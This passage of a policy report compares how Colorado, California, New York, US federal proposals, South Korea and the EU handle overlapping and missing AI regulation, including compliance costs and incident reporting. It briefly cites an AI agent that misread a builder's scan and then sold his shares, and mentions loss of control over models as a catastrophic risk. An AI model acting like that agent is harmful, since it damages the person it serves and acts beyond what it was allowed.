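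The department also had to write rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. Its October draft would presume that an AI output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true of individual cases, but companies could rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review. Without the presumption, an employer that agreed with its software every time could claim that each match was a coincidence.

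The law requires a human reviewer to be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider relevant evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not simply follow it. Crenshaw also argues that the draft demands more of reviewers than the law does, but says the law requires only the training and authority. Crenshaw's complaint about timing is stronger, because the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first isn't binding and doesn't define "egregious".

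Technology and banking groups warned that the draft could conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

Colorado's law also overlaps with new California rules that take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's rules apply only when a system makes a decision without meaningful human involvement, and only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds. Colorado's law applies to businesses of any size, and to tools that merely assist a person. A large company whose recruiters genuinely review every application could fall outside California's rules but still have to give Colorado applicants an explanation.

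If the same company lets the tool reject people automatically, both sets of rules apply. In California it must give a detailed notice beforehand and normally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. In Colorado it must give the detailed explanation after a refusal. The company can do both, so the rules duplicate rather than contradict each other, but it may need two versions of its application form.

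### State laws on the most advanced models

California and New York address catastrophic risks from AI, which Colorado's law leaves out. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and cannot punish employees who raise serious safety concerns.

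New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's model but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027 and creates a supervisory office within the state's financial regulator, because that regulator already has experience demanding documents from large companies. A sector regulator will therefore supervise a cross-cutting duty on AI developers.

These laws fill a gap, since neither the FDA nor a banking supervisor is responsible for checking whether a general model could help someone make a weapon. They also duplicate each other, so a developer may have to report the same facts about a serious incident to two states under different deadlines. To avoid similar duplication with federal rules, California's law allows the state to accept incident reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict.

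The laws rely mostly on disclosure. A developer must publish its plan and follow it, but neither state approves models before release. Like the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, the laws don't help the rejected job applicant.

### The attempt to override state laws

Federal law can override, or "pre-empt", state law, and technology companies have asked Congress to use this power to replace the growing number of state AI rules. Congress has so far refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

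The administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. None of these measures is a statute, so state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them.

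In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the FTC argues that federal law implicitly overrides a state law that conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. It names Colorado's AI Act as an example of a law that appears to make companies alter the output of their models. The example is weakened by the fact that Colorado had replaced the Act about seven weeks earlier, and the new law eliminates the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Telling a rejected applicant that the employer used software also seems unlikely to make any model less truthful. EPIC disputes that the FTC has any authority to pre-empt state law.

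Congress's most developed proposal is narrower. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill had not become law by early December.

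The FRONTIER Act would require licensed independent organisations to assess the largest developers' safety plans. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. In return, the Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. That would mainly affect the laws in California and New York. States could still regulate deployers, protect children and enforce general laws, so most of Colorado's law and the suits against OpenAI should survive.

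Pre-emption would remove duplicate incident reports, but it could also replace a working state rule with a weaker federal one. In November Trahan proposed treating the federal rules as a floor, so that more protective state laws would remain. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who decides which law is more protective. There is no simple answer if one law requires a short report within three days and another requires a full analysis within 15.

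### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), the Act's duties cover "high-impact" AI, safety measures for high-performance AI, and transparency for generative AI. It also promotes the AI industry, and the Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for both regulation and promotion.

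High-impact AI is close to the EU's high-risk category. It means AI that could seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in fields such as energy, health care, transport, hiring and lending. A company must first check whether its system qualifies, and it can ask the ministry to confirm the answer, a useful option that the EU's Act lacks. If the system qualifies, the company needs a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results as far as technically possible, measures to protect users, human oversight, and documents showing what it did.

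Under Article 34 of the Act, a company that has taken an equivalent measure under another law, in the way the government's enforcement decree allows, counts as having met the corresponding duty. A manufacturer that already manages its X-ray tool's risks under medical-device law could therefore use that work to comply with both laws. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission has to cancel a duplicated duty before a company can ignore it.

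How much this saves depends on the strength of the sectoral law. A device manufacturer can count much of its sector compliance towards the Act, but the maker of a hiring tool can count little, because no comparable sector regime covers recruitment. Korea's data protection law also gives people rights to an explanation of fully automated decisions, so a hiring tool may still be subject to two overlapping explanation requirements.

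The Act can also duplicate requirements internally. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can be both high-performance and high-impact, and must then meet both sets of requirements. This is less wasteful than it sounds, because Article 32 covers the dangers of very capable models and Articles 33 to 35 cover particular uses.

The gaps are more serious. In January 2026 the human-rights lawyers' group Minbyun and three other organisations objected that the Act protects "users" of AI, who are often the hospitals, banks and public bodies that buy it, rather than the patients or applicants it affects. The Act also bans no uses of AI. An employer that only uses a hiring tool may have no duties, even though its decisions are the ones that matter most to applicants. The EU's rules for deployers and Colorado's notice requirements give such an employer at least some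 duties.

### Duties without fines

Companies in both the EU and South Korea asked for more time. The EU postponed its high-risk duties. The Korean ministry refused to suspend the duties in its country's law but promised flexible enforcement (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). It will hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year and has opened a support desk for businesses (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*).

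*South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that this is in effect a moratorium, and quotes official documents that describe the intended effect in almost those words. It also objects that the decree narrows the Act's reach. The criticism is fair as far as the ministry's enforcement goes. But a company that has to comply today has a better reason to start its documentation than one whose duties begin in 2028, and the ministry can find unclear rules before it punishes anyone for breaking them.

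Even after the grace period, the maximum fine will be small, at 30 million won or roughly US$20,000 (Park 2026). For a large developer, complying is likely to cost many times more than the fine, so the ministry's orders and the company's reputation will matter more.

Companies in South Korea have so far mostly been working out what the AI law requires. The government published five guidelines on the main duties, according to Chambers and Partners' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reports that start-ups found the wording vague. In December 2025, a survey by the Startup Alliance, an industry group, found that 98% of AI start-ups were unprepared to comply. The law may be difficult to follow, or the companies may simply have expected no penalty.

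### Comparing the three designs

| | Duplication | Contradiction | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Several regulators can examine one lending model | Regulators can interpret "fairness" differently | Recruitment and other fields without a specialist regulator |
| United States | Different states' notices and incident reports | The federal government alleged one in Colorado's 2024 Act, but no court ruled on it | Preventive checks for bias in hiring |
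| South Korea | Explanations under AI law and data protection law | No prominent example yet | Organisations that use AI without supplying it |

Going without a horizontal law, as the UK does, removes some duplication but leaves applicants dependent on whichever regulator takes an interest. Colorado shows that having a horizontal law doesn't automatically solve this, since legislators can remove the duty to look for discrimination and keep the paperwork. Colorado's rule for lenders handles overlap most precisely, because it accepts a federal letter only if the letter contains what the state requires. The state's exemption for hospitals has no such test.

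This evidence does not support ranking the countries. In December 2026 Colorado's law had not taken effect, Korea was not fining anyone, and the UK's principles had never been binding. The countries also differ in many ways besides how they combine their laws. American attorneys general are mostly elected and can gain politically from suing a well-known company, and American plaintiffs can obtain internal documents that are hard to get elsewhere. The number of suits against OpenAI may therefore reflect American courts more than consumer law. Korea's ministry has to promote an industry that it also supervises, and the UK's regulators still apply a law derived from the GDPR, so neither country is a pure example of its own approach.

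A fairer comparison would follow one hiring tool through all of these systems and record which tests its maker ran, how much the tests cost, and whether any authority found that the tool was rejecting qualified people.

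## What does overlap cost, what does it buy, and how can regulators coordinate?

A second regulator costs money, but it may find a fault that the first one missed. American scholars have debated this trade-off since the 1960s, and economists have recently measured part of the cost to companies. There is much less evidence about the AI Act, and the best-known figure for its overlaps does not measure overlap.

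### The case for a second check

The political scientist Martin Landau published the classic defence of duplication in 1969. It opens with a flight that had rudder trouble but landed safely because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". He thought that reformers who cut every duplicated function from government were also cutting the parts that reveal mistakes. An organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", he wrote, could not detect error (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

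The arithmetic is simple. Suppose two authorities check AI systems and each misses 10% of the faulty ones. If their mistakes are independent, the share that both miss is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

Out of 1,000 faulty systems, one authority would miss 100 and the two together only ten.

Suppose those 1,000 faulty systems are among 10,000 on the market, and each check costs €20,000. The second round of checks costs €200 million and finds 90 more faulty systems, at about €2.2 million each. That may be worth paying if the faults could kill patients, but not if they mislabel holiday photographs. Two authorities also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,000 sound systems, one authority alone blocks 450, while two that can each veto a system block about 878.

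The benefit shrinks quickly if the two authorities tend to make the same mistakes, or if each works less carefully because the other exists.

| Two authorities check 1,000 faulty systems (invented figures) | Missed by both | Compared with one careful authority, which misses 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Their mistakes are independent | 10 | 90 fewer |
| Each still misses 100, but 80 of those faults are invisible to both | About 80 | 20 fewer |
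| Each relies on the other and misses 35% | About 123 | 23 more |

When the authorities share a blind spot, the second round of checks costs about €10 million for each extra fault it finds. When they rely on each other, two authorities do worse than one careful authority if each misses more than about 32% of faults. Together they then miss more than about 10% (0.32 × 0.32), which is the share one careful authority would miss.

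Assessors of AI systems are likely to miss the same faults, because they will follow the same harmonised standards and often read the same technical file. If a standard doesn't require testing a mole-checking app on dark skin, two assessors who follow it may both miss faults that such a test would reveal. Merging files and assessments saves money but removes some of the independence that makes a second check useful. An authority could keep most of the saving and still find new faults by using its own data to test the system.

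Removing duplication for lifts and medical devices would not usually eliminate a second check before sale, because one notified body applies both laws, working through two lists of requirements. A bank's credit model is closer to Landau's airliner, since a prudential supervisor and a market surveillance authority may each examine it.

The comparison with an aircraft is imperfect because an agency might slacken when another agency is doing the same work, which a spare pump doesn't do. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models this as a game in which a political leader decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort. Extra agencies can help a leader whose agencies don't share the leader's aims. But each agency may leave the work to the others, and then several can achieve less than one. So a legislature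 that wants a real second check has to make each authority answerable for its own part of the work.

### Why crowded fields still have gaps

In a 2006 article, the American law professor Jacob Gersen analysed overlapping jurisdiction, where several agencies have power over the same matter, and "underlapping" jurisdiction, where the law gives no agency power over part of a field. He argued that legislators may create overlaps deliberately, because competing agencies have a reason to develop expertise and may stop each other from straying from the law's purpose.

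*Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen 2014) calls two arrangements for sharing enforcement "either-or enforcement" and "Mother-May-I". Article 75 of the AI Act sets up something like Mother-May-I, because a national authority that suspects a leading developer's chatbot of breaking the Act has to ask the AI Office to act.

William Buzbee, another law professor, explained in 2003 why a problem can go unregulated even when many agencies could deal with it. He called such a field a "regulatory commons", by analogy with a shared pasture that nobody looks after. Each regulator has a reason to wait, because an agency that acts pays for the investigation and makes enemies, while the benefits are spread thinly and the public has no obvious agency to blame if none acts.

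This describes the AI agent that misread a builder's scan and then sold his shares, since each authority can plausibly regard the case as another's responsibility. In the Grok scandal, by contrast, authorities in several countries opened investigations within weeks. That also fits Buzbee's theory, because public anger makes it risky for a regulator to do nothing. Less dramatic failures, such as a hiring tool that slightly underrates older applicants, are more likely to go unaddressed.

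Appointing more regulators won't necessarily help with such failures. Requiring one authority to act, or at least to publish its reasons for not acting, would address the incentive directly.

### Four tools for coordination

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi examined how American agencies can share a field in a 2012 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. They wanted administrative lawyers to stop studying agencies one at a time, and Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes their aim as largely descriptive. They set out four main tools:

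- Consultation: an agency asks another for its view before acting. This is cheap, but the agency may be free to ignore the answer.
- Agreements: agencies write down who does what and how they will exchange information. These are flexible, but outsiders usually can't enforce them.
- Joint policymaking: agencies write one rule or set of guidelines together. This takes longer at the start and gives companies a single text to follow.
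- Central management: the president's staff settle disputes and set common priorities. This can break a deadlock, but it also brings political pressure into technical decisions.

The car standards that two American agencies issued together in 2010 are a good example of joint policymaking. One agency was responsible for greenhouse gas emissions and the other for fuel economy. Because burning less fuel also reduces emissions, separate rules could have forced manufacturers to design cars to meet two slightly different targets.

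European regulators already use versions of all four tools. Courts require consultation, the European Data Protection Board has published a template for agreements, and the Commission co-writes guidelines and supervises some companies centrally. The UK's voluntary forum of digital regulators relies mainly on consultation. These tools take staff time, so they make the most sense where authorities regularly handle the same cases.

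### What fragmentation costs American companies

Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, made the first systematic measurement of what companies lose when several federal agencies regulate one subject. They used the *Federal Register*, the daily journal in which US agencies publish their rules, proposals and notices, and worked in four steps:

1. They used software to sort the text published from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, by finding words that tend to appear together.
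2. They measured how widely the work on each topic was spread across agencies.
3. They measured how much of each company's annual report dealt with each topic.
4. For each company, they multiplied each topic's spread by its share of the report, and added up the results.

For example, suppose a company devotes 30% of its report to a topic with a fragmentation score of 0.8 and 70% to a topic with a score of 0.2. Its own score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. (The scores are invented.)

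Companies with higher fragmentation scores spent a larger share of their revenue on overheads and were less productive and less profitable, and their sales and assets grew more slowly. These results count against the possibility that fragmentation helps companies by letting them lobby the friendliest agency or follow the loosest rule. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also report in the final version of their paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, that fragmentation deters new companies from entering an industry and makes small ones more likely to leave. A summary by Drexel LeBow's *Regulators and Gatekeepers* suggests that companies have to hire extra staff to meet the additional requirements.

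The results are statistically strong. The comparison covers companies in the same industry and year and follows each company over time. It also accounts for the volume of regulation, so it doesn't simply show that heavily regulated companies have higher costs. But a company already struggling with regulators may write more about them in its annual report, which would raise its score without any change in how agencies divide their work.

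The most useful finding for the AI Act is that overlap did significantly less harm where agencies wrote documents together than where one agency wrote them alone. Kalmenovitz and colleagues concluded from this that inconsistent demands do more harm than merely repeated ones. Their test doesn't separate the two perfectly, because a joint document can remove repetition as well as inconsistency. Still, the result supports their recommendation that policymakers require agencies to coordinate and to write rules together.

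If the same pattern holds in Europe, joint guidelines on what counts as adequate human oversight would save companies more than another provision for combining files. But the evidence applies only partly, because it concerns several agencies regulating one subject. Under the AI Act, the same financial supervisor or notified body often applies both the Act and sector law, which should make inconsistent demands less common.

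The study also measures effects on companies but not benefits to the public. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) suggests one such benefit. It found that companies facing more fragmented regulation tend to pay higher effective tax rates, which is a cost to the companies but benefits the treasury. One possible reason is that companies used to scrutiny from several agencies also take fewer risks with their taxes.

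Potential takeover targets that faced fragmented regulation had higher overheads and production costs, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*. Buyers may also walk away because they can't price a company's regulatory risks. Investors could have the same difficulty with a start-up whose device falls under two laws.

### Where the €600,000 comes from

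The most prominent cost figure in the debate about the AI Act's overlaps comes from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE. On 7 May 2026 it welcomed the deal that moved machinery to Section B. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that the move saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer "up to €600,000 in duplicative Year 1 compliance costs".

The press release cites Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, who interviewed 23 organisations about the costs and difficulties they expected from the Act's technical standards. The number €600,000 is not among their cost estimates. An article two months earlier by DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, shows in a footnote how to reach it:

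| Part of the total | Amount | What the interviews contain |
|---|---|---|
| Annual operation | €300,000 | The top of a range that legal technology companies gave for their yearly costs |
| Certification | €200,000 | One medical technology company's estimate, which was "exceeding" this amount |
| Staff | €100,000 | The yearly cost of compliance staff that AI providers expected |

The total therefore combines answers from companies in different industries. It may count some costs twice, because a legal technology company's yearly total could already include its compliance staff. In their own conclusions, Kilian and colleagues give a range of €100,000 to €300,000 a year, so DIGITALEUROPE's figure is twice their upper estimate.

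The larger problem is that the €600,000 isn't all "duplicative". The companies were estimating the cost of complying with the AI Act, including work that no other law requires. In March, Bonefeld-Dahl called the same figure an initial cost of compliance, but by May DIGITALEUROPE was presenting all of it as duplication that the deal would eliminate. The deal can't eliminate all of it, because the Commission has to write the Act's main requirements into machinery law.

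The interview estimates also have limits, because the companies were predicting costs before the standards existed and had an interest in lighter rules. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association. The estimates could still be right, and €100,000 a year would be a significant expense for a start-up with 15 employees. They are reasonable evidence that small companies expect the Act to be expensive.

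Measuring duplication would require a different calculation. Suppose a manufacturer spends €100,000 complying with machinery law alone and €150,000 when the AI Act also applies. Of the extra €50,000, €35,000 pays for bias tests and logs that machinery law doesn't require, so only the remaining €15,000 is duplication. Nobody appears to have published such a breakdown from real accounts, which is understandable because the duties haven't started.

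### The Commission's much lower estimates

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for each AI application, plus €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. The one-off costs come to at most €14,500, about one-fortieth of DIGITALEUROPE's figure.

Much of the difference comes from quality management systems. The research institute CEPS, which co-wrote the study behind the impact assessment, estimated that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company pays the full amount only if it has no system already, as CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because they believed most companies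 already had a system, and said including it would be "misleading".

That assumption is sensible for a medical device maker, which already needs a quality system under device law, but much less convincing for a new company that sells hiring software. The Commission's figure is therefore too low for many newcomers, while the full cost of a new system overstates what most established manufacturers would pay. Those manufacturers have the most duplicated duties under overlapping laws, but their additional costs may be among the smallest.

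CEPS also disputed a widely reported estimate that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had apparently applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. CEPS had meant the 17% to apply only to high-risk systems at companies that did none of the required work already. DIGITALEUROPE's May press release still cites the Center's paper for its prediction that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

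The Commission's total could also be too low. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, but appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets* found a significantly larger share among AI start-ups. The Commission's review board initially gave the impact assessment a negative opinion. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promises that the whole digital simplification package of November 2025 will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers changes to the rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, so it doesn't show how much the AI changes alone would save.

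Compliance budgets leave out some losses, such as products that firms abandon. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose machines kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at the AI Act's requirements. That is a loss if the camera was safe. But a camera that mistakes a crouching worker for an animal could leave a machine running, so it seems fair to require evidence that it recognises all kinds of people. One requirement on the manufacturer's list, a data protection impact assessment, comes from the GDPR and would remain without the AI Act.

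### What three studies of the AI Act found

Three broader studies have looked for overlaps across several laws. None of them measured costs that companies had actually paid.

*The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations* (Hacker, 2024), a legal analysis commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung's reframe[Tech] project, compares the Act with the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the rules for finance, medicine and cars. According to reframe[Tech], Hacker found that in health care, contradictory requirements and an overloaded approval system could delay AI that diagnoses cancer or writes medical reports. In the car industry, manufacturers have to fit driver-assistance systems into existing safety and liability rules. Hacker mainly recommends using Commission rules or guidance from national supervisors to integrate the existing laws better, and reviewing those laws regularly.

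The European Parliament's study by Graux and colleagues concentrates on digital legislation and draws mainly on the legal texts. It finds that most duties are reasonable individually but cause problems when they all apply to the same company. For example, a company that makes a connected product with AI may have to give users access to their data under the EU's Data Act while also meeting the AI Act's rules on how it designs the system. Graux and colleagues think these burdens may hurt small European companies more than large foreign ones, which can afford bigger legal departments. They recommend joint guidance and mutual recognition of assessments first, then light amendments, and eventually a simpler set of digital laws.

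*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on the views of people affected, gathered through 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society. Interviewees mostly supported the AI Act's aims but were frustrated by how it fits with other laws. The software company SAP complained that several laws require reports about what will probably be the same incident. BMW pointed out that the AI Act and the GDPR define biometric data differently.

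The German online bank N26 saw "more or less 90% overlap" between the AI Act's conformity assessment and the German supervisor's rules on banks' models. This is one bank's impression of how similar the requirements are, and it is a poor guide to cost. The remaining 10% could take longer than everything else if it includes searching ten years of loan records for discrimination.

The study also reports a possible contradiction between device law and the AI Act. Device law requires clinical evidence before a product gets its CE mark, but some readers think the Act requires the mark before anyone tests the product on patients. Under that reading, a manufacturer could not comply with both. However, Article 60 of the Act leaves product law's rules on real-world testing in place, so the better reading seems to be that clinical trials can go ahead before the product has its mark. Brief official guidance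 could settle the question.

Hacker and colleagues chose their interviewees to cover a range of views, so the results can't show how common each problem is. The German AI Association supported the work, and the recommendations include moving more product laws towards the Section B model, which many of the association's members would welcome. But civil society groups also took part, and some said companies had helped cause the delays that those companies now give as a reason to reopen the law.

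### One faulty system, several reports

SAP's complaint about incident reports is easy to test with an example. Suppose that in early 2028, after the high-risk duties have started, a bank updates a credit-scoring system it built itself. The new version refuses applicants with foreign names whom the old one would have accepted. It also shows some customers other people's income records. The bank notices both problems at 9 a.m. on a Monday and decides at 1 p.m. that this is a major incident.

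| Law | Who receives the report? | Deadline | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, the law on financial firms' technology risks | The financial supervisor | Four hours after the bank classes the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it notices; an update within 72 hours of the first report; a final report within a month of the update | Monday, 5 p.m., then Thursday, 5 p.m. |
| GDPR | The data protection authority | 72 hours after the bank becomes aware, where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
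| GDPR | The affected customers, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay | As soon as possible |
| AI Act | The market surveillance authority, usually the national financial supervisor | Once the bank has established a probable link to the AI system, and at most 15 days after it becomes aware | Tuesday, two weeks later, at the latest |

The bank doesn't file a separate report under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, because DORA's reporting rules replace those of NIS2 for banks. A cloud company that hosts the scoring system might have to file one. Graux and colleagues find that the AI Act and NIS2 overlap especially in incident reporting, so an electricity company with a faulty AI system could have a similar number of reports to file. If an attacker exploited a flaw in purchased software, the software's maker may also have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act.

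All the reports to authorities will contain the same basic facts, such as when the fault began, how many people it affected and what the bank did about it, but each has a different purpose. The financial supervisor needs to know on the first day whether the bank's services are working. The data protection authority needs to know whose records leaked and what could happen to those people. The AI Act report has to explain how the system caused the harm, which may take engineers a week to find out. A single deadline would therefore make one report too late or another too speculative.

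The AI Act has two provisions to limit double reporting. Under Article 73(9), providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law must report only incidents that breach EU rules protecting fundamental rights. Article 73(10) sets the same limit for medical devices, whose makers already report injuries under device law.

These provisions barely help the bank. The Act doesn't list the equivalent laws, although DORA is an obvious candidate. Even if DORA counts, the bank still has to report both faults, since refusing people because of their names is discrimination and leaking their income records infringes their right to data protection. Article 73(9) would help more if the update had crashed the scoring system and caused serious financial damage without violating anyone's rights.

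The limit on AI Act reporting is more useful for medical devices. If an X-ray tool misses collapsed lungs and patients suffer, the manufacturer reports the injuries only under device law. It must also report under the AI Act if the failure breaches fundamental-rights rules, for example because the tool discriminates against women.

### One place to report

As a remedy, the Commission proposed in November 2025 "a single-entry point where companies can meet all incident-reporting obligations" (European Union, 2025). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run it and pass each report to the right authorities. The Commission also proposed to relax the GDPR's rule on reporting data leaks, so that companies would report only those likely to pose a high risk and would have 96 hours to do so.

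The factsheet's promise is broader than the measure itself. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes the measure as a way to streamline reports of cybersecurity incidents. The proposal covers reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA, among others, but doesn't appear to include serious incidents under the AI Act, which the Commission amended through a separate law. The bank could send its DORA and GDPR reports through one website but would still need another channel for its AI Act reports.

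The proposal is part of the digital omnibus that would also change the GDPR. Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* reported in spring 2026 that negotiations on the proposal had not started, and it was still not law in early December. Even after adoption, ENISA would have to build the system. The system would also need a backup, since an attack that disabled the only reporting channel would prevent every company from reporting just when many had something to report.

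A shared website saves less work than a shared form, because the bank still has to write several reports if each authority keeps its own definitions and questions. The American evidence suggests that authorities should first agree on terms, such as when a company becomes "aware" of an incident and how to count the people affected. The Commission has promised guidance on reporting serious incidents under the AI Act and could write the part on these terms with the financial and data protection authorities.

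The authorities could also agree on a common form before the portal exists. The bank would give the basic facts once and add a short section for each authority as information became available. Professional secrecy would matter less, because the bank would send the form to every authority entitled to a report. The authorities should still investigate separately where their questions differ. If the bank wrongly blames the leak on a careless employee, everyone who reads the shared form will start with the same mistake, and someone will have to test the system to discover it.
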